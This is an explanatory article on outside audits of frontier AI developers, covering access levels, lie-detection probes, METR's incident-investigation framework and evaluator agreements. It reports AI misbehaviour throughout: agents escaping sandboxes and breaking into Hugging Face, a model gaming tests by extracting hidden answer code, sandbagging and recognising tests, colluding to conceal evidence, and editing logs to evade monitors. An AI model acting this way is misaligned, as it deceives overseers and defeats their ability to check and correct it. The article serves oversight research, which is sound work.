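# What outside auditors of AI developers can see, and what limits them

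## What an outside investigation of an AI developer involves

In an outside investigation of an AI developer, people the company does not employ examine the AI models it trains, or how it trains, tests and uses them. The developers discussed here are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Outside evaluators began in 2023 with short tests of single models. By November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let some evaluators work inside the company. What evaluators can establish depends on how much of the evidence they see, and much of that evidence is produced before a model is released to the public.

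### How a developer makes a model, and what each stage leaves behind

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training. In pre-training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve its prediction of each next piece. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent, which works through long tasks by issuing commands and using software tools. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grading program scores the attempt, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A badly written grader can reward cheating, so an investigator may want access to the grader's code as well as the model.

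Training leaves behind the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training. An investigator can compare checkpoints to find out roughly when a habit appeared. Training also leaves transcripts, which are records of individual runs of an agent. Each contains the agent's commands, their results and its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that assessors who could read the chain of thought identified cases of scheming and of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) that might otherwise have been missed.

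The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests, so that testers can measure what the model could do without its safeguards. The developer chooses which test results to publish.

Staff also use new models before anyone outside the company can. AI agents write code and run experiments, and monitoring software flags suspicious actions for people to review. This internal use leaves logs, alarms and incident reports. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, argued in a January 2025 post in its *Updates* that a test shortly before release comes too late to catch harm from internal use. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public tests also cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and measuring that takes direct evidence from within the companies.

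When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model, the tests and their main results. Anyone with an account can then test the model, and evaluators sometimes do so without the developer's involvement, as METR did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

Engineers remember things that were never written down, such as which test they dropped for lack of time and which alarm everybody had learned to ignore. In November 2026, OpenAI described what it would open to outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted its list, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with researchers. The list covers most of the inventory above, but each assessor gets only what its own assessment needs.

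### Three activities that people call an audit

A hypothetical case shows the differences. A developer gives an agent hacking exercises in a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to have no internet access. The agent finds a gap in the sandbox, reaches the internet and copies files from a stranger's server. An engineer notices the next morning and stops the run.

In a bounded test, the evaluator fixes the question and method in advance. The evaluator might rebuild the sandbox, leave a similar gap in it and run the model 200 times. If the agent gets out in 30 runs, this model, with these instructions and this gap, escapes about 15% of the time, give or take five percentage points. That result is solid, and other people can check it. But it doesn't show whether agents had escaped before or whether the staff already knew about the original gap.

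A test with a limited scope can still examine its target in depth. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. Its team then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider takes control of the agent's behaviour. The combination worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI calls some of its outside testing "open-ended", meaning that the evaluators choose their own methods, but the model and the capability to be tested are still chosen beforehand.

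A reviewer of the developer's own safety report starts from what the company wrote. Suppose the company in the invented case writes that the escape was the only one, because a monitor checks every run. The reviewer can ask whether the monitor would have caught a less obvious escape, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. But if the monitor was switched off for two weeks in May and the company left that out, a reviewer who has only the report will not find out.

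Reviews make most sense where repeating the work would take too many resources. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment to do that, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise its method and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response to some of their advice and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in a similar way since October 2025.

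In an open-ended investigation, the evaluator may follow the evidence to new questions, records and people. Here, the evaluator would start with the transcript of the escape. If it contains a password that the agent could only have got from another run, the evaluator can ask for that run and might find an earlier escape. An engineer might then remember a third, in spring, and say who decided not to report it. The training records could show whether the grader had been rewarding such behavior all along. No one could have listed these requests on the first day, because each depended on the answer to the one before. Only this kind of investigation can address how often the incident had happened, why, and who knew, which are the questions that matter most afterward. It can still fail if the logs are gone or a witness is mistaken, and its findings are harder for an outsider to reproduce than a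 count of 30 in 200.

Evaluators and developers make much the same distinctions. METR lists its model evaluations separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments. In July 2026 it also published an outline of the questions an outside investigation of an incident should answer and the access it might require. That September, OpenAI put the investigation of serious misalignment incidents in a separate category, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

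### The evaluators and who pays them

METR, which began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and assesses the risk that developers lose control of those agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* page includes a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with that model's pre-release checkpoints. Transluce studies model behaviour and, in its work for OpenAI, the quality of the company's own alignment tests. SecureBio uses tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test to assess whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are taxpayer-funded government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with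 developers.

The private groups are funded in different ways. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models. It wrote in 2025 that some decline and that no payment depends on the result, but it did not name those who accept. Evaluators that refuse payment have one less reason to please a developer, but those that work with unreleased models still need its goodwill to get the next one.

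Evaluators also sign non-disclosure agreements, in which they promise to keep what they learn confidential. The sample terms OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before they publish.

### From early tests to embedded evaluators

The first evaluations on METR's list are from March 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. That July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2023), told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had submitted its models to independent evaluators.

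The next entry on the list dates from August 2024. The gap in publications does not prove that outside evaluators lacked access, but other evidence from that year suggests that their access was inconsistent. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had supported outside evaluations before deployment since GPT-4, yet the *GPT-4o system card* states that METR and Apollo Research did their assessments after the text version of that model was in use.

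Access widened in 2025. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. For GPT-5, it added selected internal test results, models with fewer safeguards and, for several groups, access to the chain of thought.

In early 2026, outside examinations began to shift from models to the companies that develop them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose from it. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find their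 weak points.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) recounts that outside researchers later found further incidents, which they said OpenAI had known about and kept quiet.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among the staff. The comparison is loose, since a bank supervisor works for a regulator, while an embedded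 evaluator is there at the company's invitation. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's offer as including desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings.

Amodei's reason applies directly to reviews of safety reports. Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote, in a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singled out. Someone inside the company can look for what the reports leave out.

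Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that employee-like access for independent evaluators was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month OpenAI set out more guarded terms. OpenAI and the evaluator agree on a defined request for each evaluation, and access is proportionate to that request, within the limits of law, security and intellectual property. In November it signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and METR is examining a single large training run. The article welcomed the agreements but judged them well short of the pledge. It also pointed out that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices,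 which was the first job on Amodei's list.

OpenAI responded in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair description of a first attempt, but the agreements are still not employee-like. Amodei wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed that the law require them.

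### What an evaluator can lack

The sandbox case also shows how incomplete access limits an investigation. If the company provides the public version of the model instead of the checkpoint that escaped, later training may already have changed the behaviour in question. An evaluator with the right checkpoint but no records can measure how often the agent escapes in a new test, but cannot learn how often it escaped before. Records help little without people who can explain which of several thousand folders holds the runs from May and why the monitor has a gap there.

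Where evaluators work affects what they can see, because some material never leaves the company's own network. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop can also look up a small detail in a minute, while one working outside must file a request and justify it.

Time limits how much an evaluator can use everything else. At 20 minutes a transcript, one person can read about 120 in a working week. If the training run produced 50,000 transcripts, reading them all would take that person eight years, so the evaluator reads a sample or has another AI model do most of the reading.

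## Access to the model

Developers usually let outside evaluators run a model through an API. The evaluator's software sends text to the model and receives its replies over this connection, while the model stays on the developer's servers. An evaluator with only this connection has black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the raw chain of thought or the probabilities the model assigns to each word. White-box access includes the weights and everything the model computes from them.

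Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples) as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts most fine-tuning as grey-box and the raw chain of thought as black-box. A reader therefore learns little from the label "grey-box" unless the evaluator also lists what the developer provided.

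### What each kind of access adds

With black-box access, an evaluator can ask the model a set of questions, write attacks by hand, or have a program try thousands of variations on a prompt and keep those that come closest to producing a harmful answer. If the evaluator has only the public version, the safeguards make the results hard to interpret. Suppose the model refuses 90 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus and answers the other 10 correctly. It might be able to answer all 100, or only those 10. A helpful-only version, with the developer's input and output filters switched off, attempts all of them. Testing both versions also shows how much protection the safeguards provide.

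The raw chain of thought helps evaluators explain a model's failures. A model that gives a wrong answer may be unable to produce the right one, or it may have reached the right one in its reasoning and then output something else. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from the answer alone, but they sometimes can from the chain of thought, provided that it reflects how the model produced its answer.

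Evaluators need fewer queries if they can see a model's output probabilities. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model that receives a request for help with a theft begins its reply with "Yes" one time in 500. An evaluator who collects 500 replies has a 37% chance of never seeing that "Yes", while one who can see the probabilities can read its probability, 0.002, from a single query. Developers usually supply the logarithms of the probabilities, because adding the logarithms for each token gives the logarithm of the whole reply's probability. The method works best for short answers, since a long harmful reply can take millions of forms, each with a tiny probability.

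Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can better estimate the limit of its abilities, which matters especially if customers will also be able to fine-tune it or the developer plans to publish the weights.

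A model processes text in a series of layers, and activations are the numbers that each layer computes. Evaluators can train a probe, a small program that uses these numbers to estimate something about the model, such as whether its current reply is a lie. They can also change the numbers and see how the model's behavior changes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a method that erases a concept such as gender from the activations. If the model's decisions then change, the concept was affecting them, even if the model never mentioned it.

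White-box access also provides gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one of the model's inputs or internal numbers changed slightly. An attacker with gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt most increase the chance of a harmful answer, while a black-box attacker has to use trial and error. Gradients can also help find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently when a certain phrase appears.

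Full white-box access includes a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate form, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but the developer keeps control of the weights. In their comparison, it allows every technique that full white-box access allows except copying the weights.

### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the known voluntary audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and a few documents. Their first objection to this practice is that evaluators cannot try every possible input. Evaluators pick the inputs that seem relevant, so they miss failures with unusual triggers. For example, if a three-token phrase triggers a backdoor and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible phrases.

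An evaluator with only black-box access also cannot examine the system's parts separately. If the system refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it, and a filter may fail when the request is reworded. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations of their decisions often differ from what actually produced them. Even when a black-box test finds a failure, it gives the developer little help in fixing it. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but if it doesn't know the cause, the same problem may return in another form.

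Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had. They also conclude that white-box access, together with information about how the developer built the system, allows far more scrutiny. They think this holds even for a model the public will only use as a black box.

Google had taken nearly the opposite position in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, but it is reasonable for some questions. For example, an auditor can best find out how often a system misreads ordinary invoices by testing it on a sample of them.

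The case against black-box audits is much stronger when the auditor wants to show that something is absent. A thousand refusals don't prove that a model can't produce working instructions for a nerve agent, whereas a single set of such instructions proves that it can, whatever access the auditor had.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites some experimental support from an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in 2025. A team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, and a team with only API access did not. The result fits Casper's argument, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed or whether something less than the weights would have been enough.

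### How much access is enough

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by simulating thousands of small audits. They varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the computing power, and recorded how well the audit went with each combination. Instead of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit with the information available at that level of access. They used the probe's number of parameters, or adjustable values, as a proxy for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks, with different random choices of data and starting values.

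In the fairness task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups. If a model says yes to 70% of one group and 50% of the other, the fairness gap is 0.20. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that take five numbers and return yes or no, with fairness gaps of many sizes. The probe had 500 to 200,000 parameters and could make 4 to 100 queries for each estimate.

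Increasing the number of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small effect is expected, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor already sees those outputs. Google's argument holds for this task, though Casper and colleagues would answer that a model can pass such a statistical test and still reach its decisions through biased reasoning, which the task did not measure.

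In the second task, a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a different query from the one the auditor sent. API access has this weakness because the auditor can't see what the developer's servers do with a query. For each query to one of 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers found a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and substituted its result. The probe then had to tell honest results from substituted ones.

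The probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen dishonest case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the classifier's yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the classifier's raw numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the hidden layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7, though this includes audits with a single query per classifier, which were little better than guessing. Going beyond about 100 queries hardly helped.

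The researchers also tried a cruder deception, in which the developer swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite answer and ignored the confidence. Those inputs lay close to the border between yes and no, so their raw scores were close to zero, and a probe given the raw score caught nearly all of them. In a case like this, the access an auditor needs depends on how carefully the developer hides the deception.

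The third task, lie detection, used four real language models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). Anyone can download their weights, so the researchers could examine every layer. They took transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. It had roughly 1,200 to 30,000 parameters and learned from 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

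With the largest probe, the AUROC averaged over the four models was:

| What the auditor received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit of seeing a model's hidden layers came from the first one. Extra transcripts helped an auditor without access to hidden layers about three times as much as an auditor with it, but on average even 3,000 transcripts did not make up for the lack of access. Computing power mattered little. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

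#### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues varied the three resources together, so they could look for combinations that worked equally well. On Mistral, an auditor with output probabilities and 3,000 transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.883. An auditor who also had one hidden layer needed only 180 transcripts to reach 0.884. At this level of quality, access to the hidden layer made up for about 2,800 transcripts, so a developer that didn't want to open the layer could have provided those transcripts instead, with practically the same result.

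The number of extra transcripts needed to make up for not seeing the hidden layer varies. On a lower curve, 1,000 transcripts with probabilities (0.856) did about as well as 100 with the hidden layer (0.849), a factor of ten. On Gemma, the factor was about 30. On Llama and Qwen, the researchers found no such factor within the range they tested, because 100 transcripts with the hidden layer still beat 3,000 without it (0.983 against 0.884 on Qwen). An auditor therefore could not apply a factor worked out on Mistral to Qwen.

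Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical of such trades. They argue that different kinds of access generally can't replace one another. Their example is backdoors, which are very hard to find from outside even for an evaluator with the full training dataset. The dishonest-developer task supports their view, since no number of queries could make up for having only yes-or-no answers. Trading seems to work only when the outputs already contain a faint version of the signal the auditor wants, which more queries can make clearer.

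#### What happened with unfamiliar lies

The scores in the table are for the kind of lie the researchers trained the probes on. They then tested the same probes, without further training, on other kinds. In one set, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous science, and the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In another, the model denied knowing the answer. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds.

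On the multiple-choice lies, the probe scored lower on two of the three models tested when it had access to all the layers rather than just output probabilities. Its score fell from 0.57 to 0.49 on Llama and from 0.56 to 0.47 on Mistral. When the probe had access to hidden layers, training it on more transcripts of familiar lies also lowered its average score on new ones. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information let the probe learn details peculiar to the lies in its training set, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. This matters for real investigations because an auditor looking for deception in a new model doesn't know what form it will take.

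In these simulated audits, the researchers already knew which replies were lies and could train the probes on labelled examples, an advantage no real auditor has. However, a human investigator can choose each query based on the last answer, which the probes could not do. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum for what each combination allows. Two of the three tasks used tiny networks and artificial data, and the third used a benchmark. The results don't establish how many queries a developer could offer in place of access to a current frontier model. They are more useful for showing that the right package depends on the question, and that a developer and an evaluator can sometimes bargain over it.

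### What developers provide in practice

Charnock and colleagues proposed three standard levels of access in January 2026, partly to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice requires. Each level includes at least 20 working days for testing. At each higher level, the evaluator learns more about how the developer deploys the model and how it ran its own tests, but learns more about the training data and safeguards only at the highest level.

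Access Level 1 provides an API, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the raw chain of thought and the option to turn off safety filters. It is proposed for minor updates and low-risk models. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how each token is chosen, and the safety filters' responses. It might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor. Access Level 3 gives access to activations, gradients and the filters themselves, and would be for the largest jumps in capability or for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

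They judged Level 2 clearly within reach of the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the British and American government institutes filter scores and details of how their safeguards worked. But outside evaluators had not yet tried Level 3, white-box access, on any closed model, so most of the evidence for its value came from models with public weights. OpenAI's later agreement with Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, may start to change that.

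METR listed everything it received for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, including the raw chain of thought. It also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running the model as an agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company. The list does not include output probabilities, fine-tuning access, activations or weights. METR's access to the model, one of the most capable of its time, was close to Charnock's lowest level.

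METR used the package to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

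METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This interval was so wide because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

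More access to the model might not have fixed this, because an evaluator with the weights would still have had to decide whether a successful cheat counts as ability. With the access it had, METR was able to find the cheating and report all three figures, in a post that OpenAI had the right to approve.

### When a model recognises a test

An auditor who relies on a behavioural test assumes that the model will act in use as it did in the test. This assumption fails if the model can tell the two apart and adjusts its behaviour. Good behaviour in the test could then mean that the model always behaves well, or that it behaves well only when it recognises a test.

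The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the weaker the evidence from a clean result. For example, an evaluator might stage a situation 20 times for a model that misbehaves in that situation whenever it believes the situation is real. If the model has a 50% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, its chance of getting through all 20 without misbehaving is about one in a million, so a clean result is strong evidence that a model is not of this kind. If it has a 95% chance of recognising each test, its chance of getting through all 20 is 36%. If it recognises every test, a clean result is no evidence, however many tests are run. Real tests are also not independent, because one evaluator's tests tend to resemble each other, and a model that recognises one is likely to recognise the next.

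OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.5. To test whether the model would sandbag, Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% to 100%. An evaluator with only black-box access would have seen just these scores and reported a good result. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

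The high scores are still some evidence, because the model also did well on the nearly half of samples that showed no such suspicion. But the 52% counts only suspicion that was visible in the reasoning. If the model could recognise a test without writing about it, the true share was higher, and the chain of thought doesn't show by how much.

White-box access offers a possible way around the problem. Tlaie and Farrell argue that because a model's behaviour varies with its situation, evaluators should look for harmful abilities in its internal workings, where they may be detectable whatever the model does in a test. For instance, probes on activations might catch sandbagging. But someone has to train the probe on known examples, and Goyal and colleagues found that probes with full access could do no better than chance on a kind of lie that was absent from their training examples. A probe for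 sandbagging could fail in the same way, and the evaluator would have no easy way to notice.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly obvious, OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and the company had chosen to share it. OpenAI had also avoided training the model against its chain of thought. Such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions.

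If a developer's next model appears to misbehave much less, either training has improved it or it has learned to evade the monitoring. The two could look the same in a test before release. METR wrote that evaluators cannot tell them apart with traditional pre-release evaluations, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

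## Access to training data, code, logs and internal documents

A model's weights contain no record of which training examples shaped them. An evaluator who finds that a model cheats on programming tasks can measure the behavior in detail without learning what caused it. The model may have learned it in pre-training, from descriptions of such tricks on the internet, or in reinforcement learning, from a grader that gave full marks to solutions that cheated. The two causes would need different fixes, and in the second case the developer would also need to check what else the grader had rewarded.

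Outsiders learn some facts about training only because the developer discloses them. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the report Anthropic published in August 2026, including that the company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had exposed chains of thought to grading pressure. An evaluator with only the finished model might have suspected either, but could hardly have confirmed it.

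Tests are also a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since the usual worry is that models behave better in tests. The models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models. But an evaluator who wants the actual rate of misbehavior needs complete logs of actual use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a rate from that count would also require the number of runs in which nothing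 went wrong.

Testing a model cannot show what the company knew. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. To find out whether someone dismissed an alarm during a delay like this, an investigator needs to see the alarm records and internal messages and interview the staff involved.

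### METR's framework for investigations after an incident

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration wrote in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question, and that a rigorous inquiry could require access to design decisions and governance controls as well as the model. METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (28 July 2026) covers one such inquiry. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

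In The Decoder's summary, METR's questions fall into two groups, one on the scope and character of the misbehaviour and one on its root causes. METR also lists the access that researchers would need. Matching the two gives roughly this:

| Group | Question | Access needed to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Complete transcripts, the exact checkpoints, the set-up of the environment |
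| Behaviour | Which safeguards were active? | Monitoring logs and settings, staff who ran the monitors |
| Behaviour | How did the agent's reasoning develop? | Transcripts with the raw chain of thought |
| Behaviour | Did the agent try to deceive people? | Transcripts, the agent's reports to staff, logs that the agent could not alter |
| Behaviour | Did several copies of the model collude? | Transcripts of every copy, with times, and any messages between them |
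| Behaviour | Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the same checkpoints in altered versions of the situation |
| Root causes | Did particular reinforcement learning runs strengthen the behaviour? | Training transcripts with their scores, the training environments, the graders' code |
| Root causes | Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly? | A series of checkpoints, monitoring flags from training, staff |
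| Root causes | Would the planned countermeasures remove the causes? | The plans, staff, and a model trained with the changes |

Even complete transcripts cannot show whether an agent would have behaved worse in other circumstances, because they record only what happened. If an agent stole the answers to a test, for example, an evaluator could rebuild the situation so that the agent has to delete somebody's files to get the answers, and see whether it still takes them. The evaluator needs the original environment as well as the model, since a rough imitation may change the agent's behaviour or let it recognise that it is being evaluated.

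Excerpts are risky for most of the other questions about behaviour. An agent may state a plan early in a run and carry it out hours later, so an excerpt can miss one or the other. Collusion is even harder to spot in an excerpt, because a message that looks harmless in one agent's transcript may be the instruction that another agent acted on.

METR suggests running prompt-based classifiers over the training data to find out how often similar behaviour occurred in training. The evaluator writes a question such as "Did the agent alter the tests that it was supposed to pass?", and a language model applies it to each transcript. The method is fast, but the evaluator needs access to the flagged transcripts to check them for false positives. Suppose 1,000 of a million transcripts contain the behaviour, and the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 10,890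 transcripts, of which only 900, about one in twelve, are real cases. If the developer ran the classifier and shared only the total, the evaluator would receive a figure nearly eleven times too high.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also recommends ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model without it and compare the results. Ablations provide the most direct evidence of a cause, but this evidence is also the hardest to get because the evaluator needs the training code, the data and enough computing power to repeat at least part of a training run.

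METR acknowledges that an investigation on this scale could take weeks or months. It suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

### METR's proposals of October 2026

In October METR extended its proposals from incidents to regular assessments. An incident investigation starts from a known event, but an alignment assessment also has to look for misbehaviour that nobody has reported. Mother Jones describes the proposal as an attempt at a comprehensive way to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example.

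METR wrote that evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones reports that this includes training code and the company's simulation tools.

An agent's behaviour depends on the software around the model, including the tools it can call, the instructions it starts with and what happens when a command fails. An outsider with API access has to imitate this software, while an employee can run the original environment, change one setting and run it again. Training code also contains decisions that don't appear in transcripts. For example, it might discard failed attempts before the model is trained on them, or cut the end off long transcripts before they are graded.

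OpenAI agreed to give less access in November. According to its announcement, quoted by thezvi, METR gets checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and misalignment monitoring records, all from the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can repeat its searches and experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the "broad survey of misalignment" METR had proposed. The difference could matter if a model's habit began before this run, because an evaluator who found it at the first checkpoint would need earlier records to trace its origin.

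The agreement covers failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. The unflagged transcripts are valuable because an evaluator who received only flagged runs could not see those failures. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

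Even complete logs may be unreliable. METR warned in a post of 6 October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security. If an agent can edit its own log, an investigator cannot treat a lack of suspicious entries as evidence that nothing happened.

### Four classes of information

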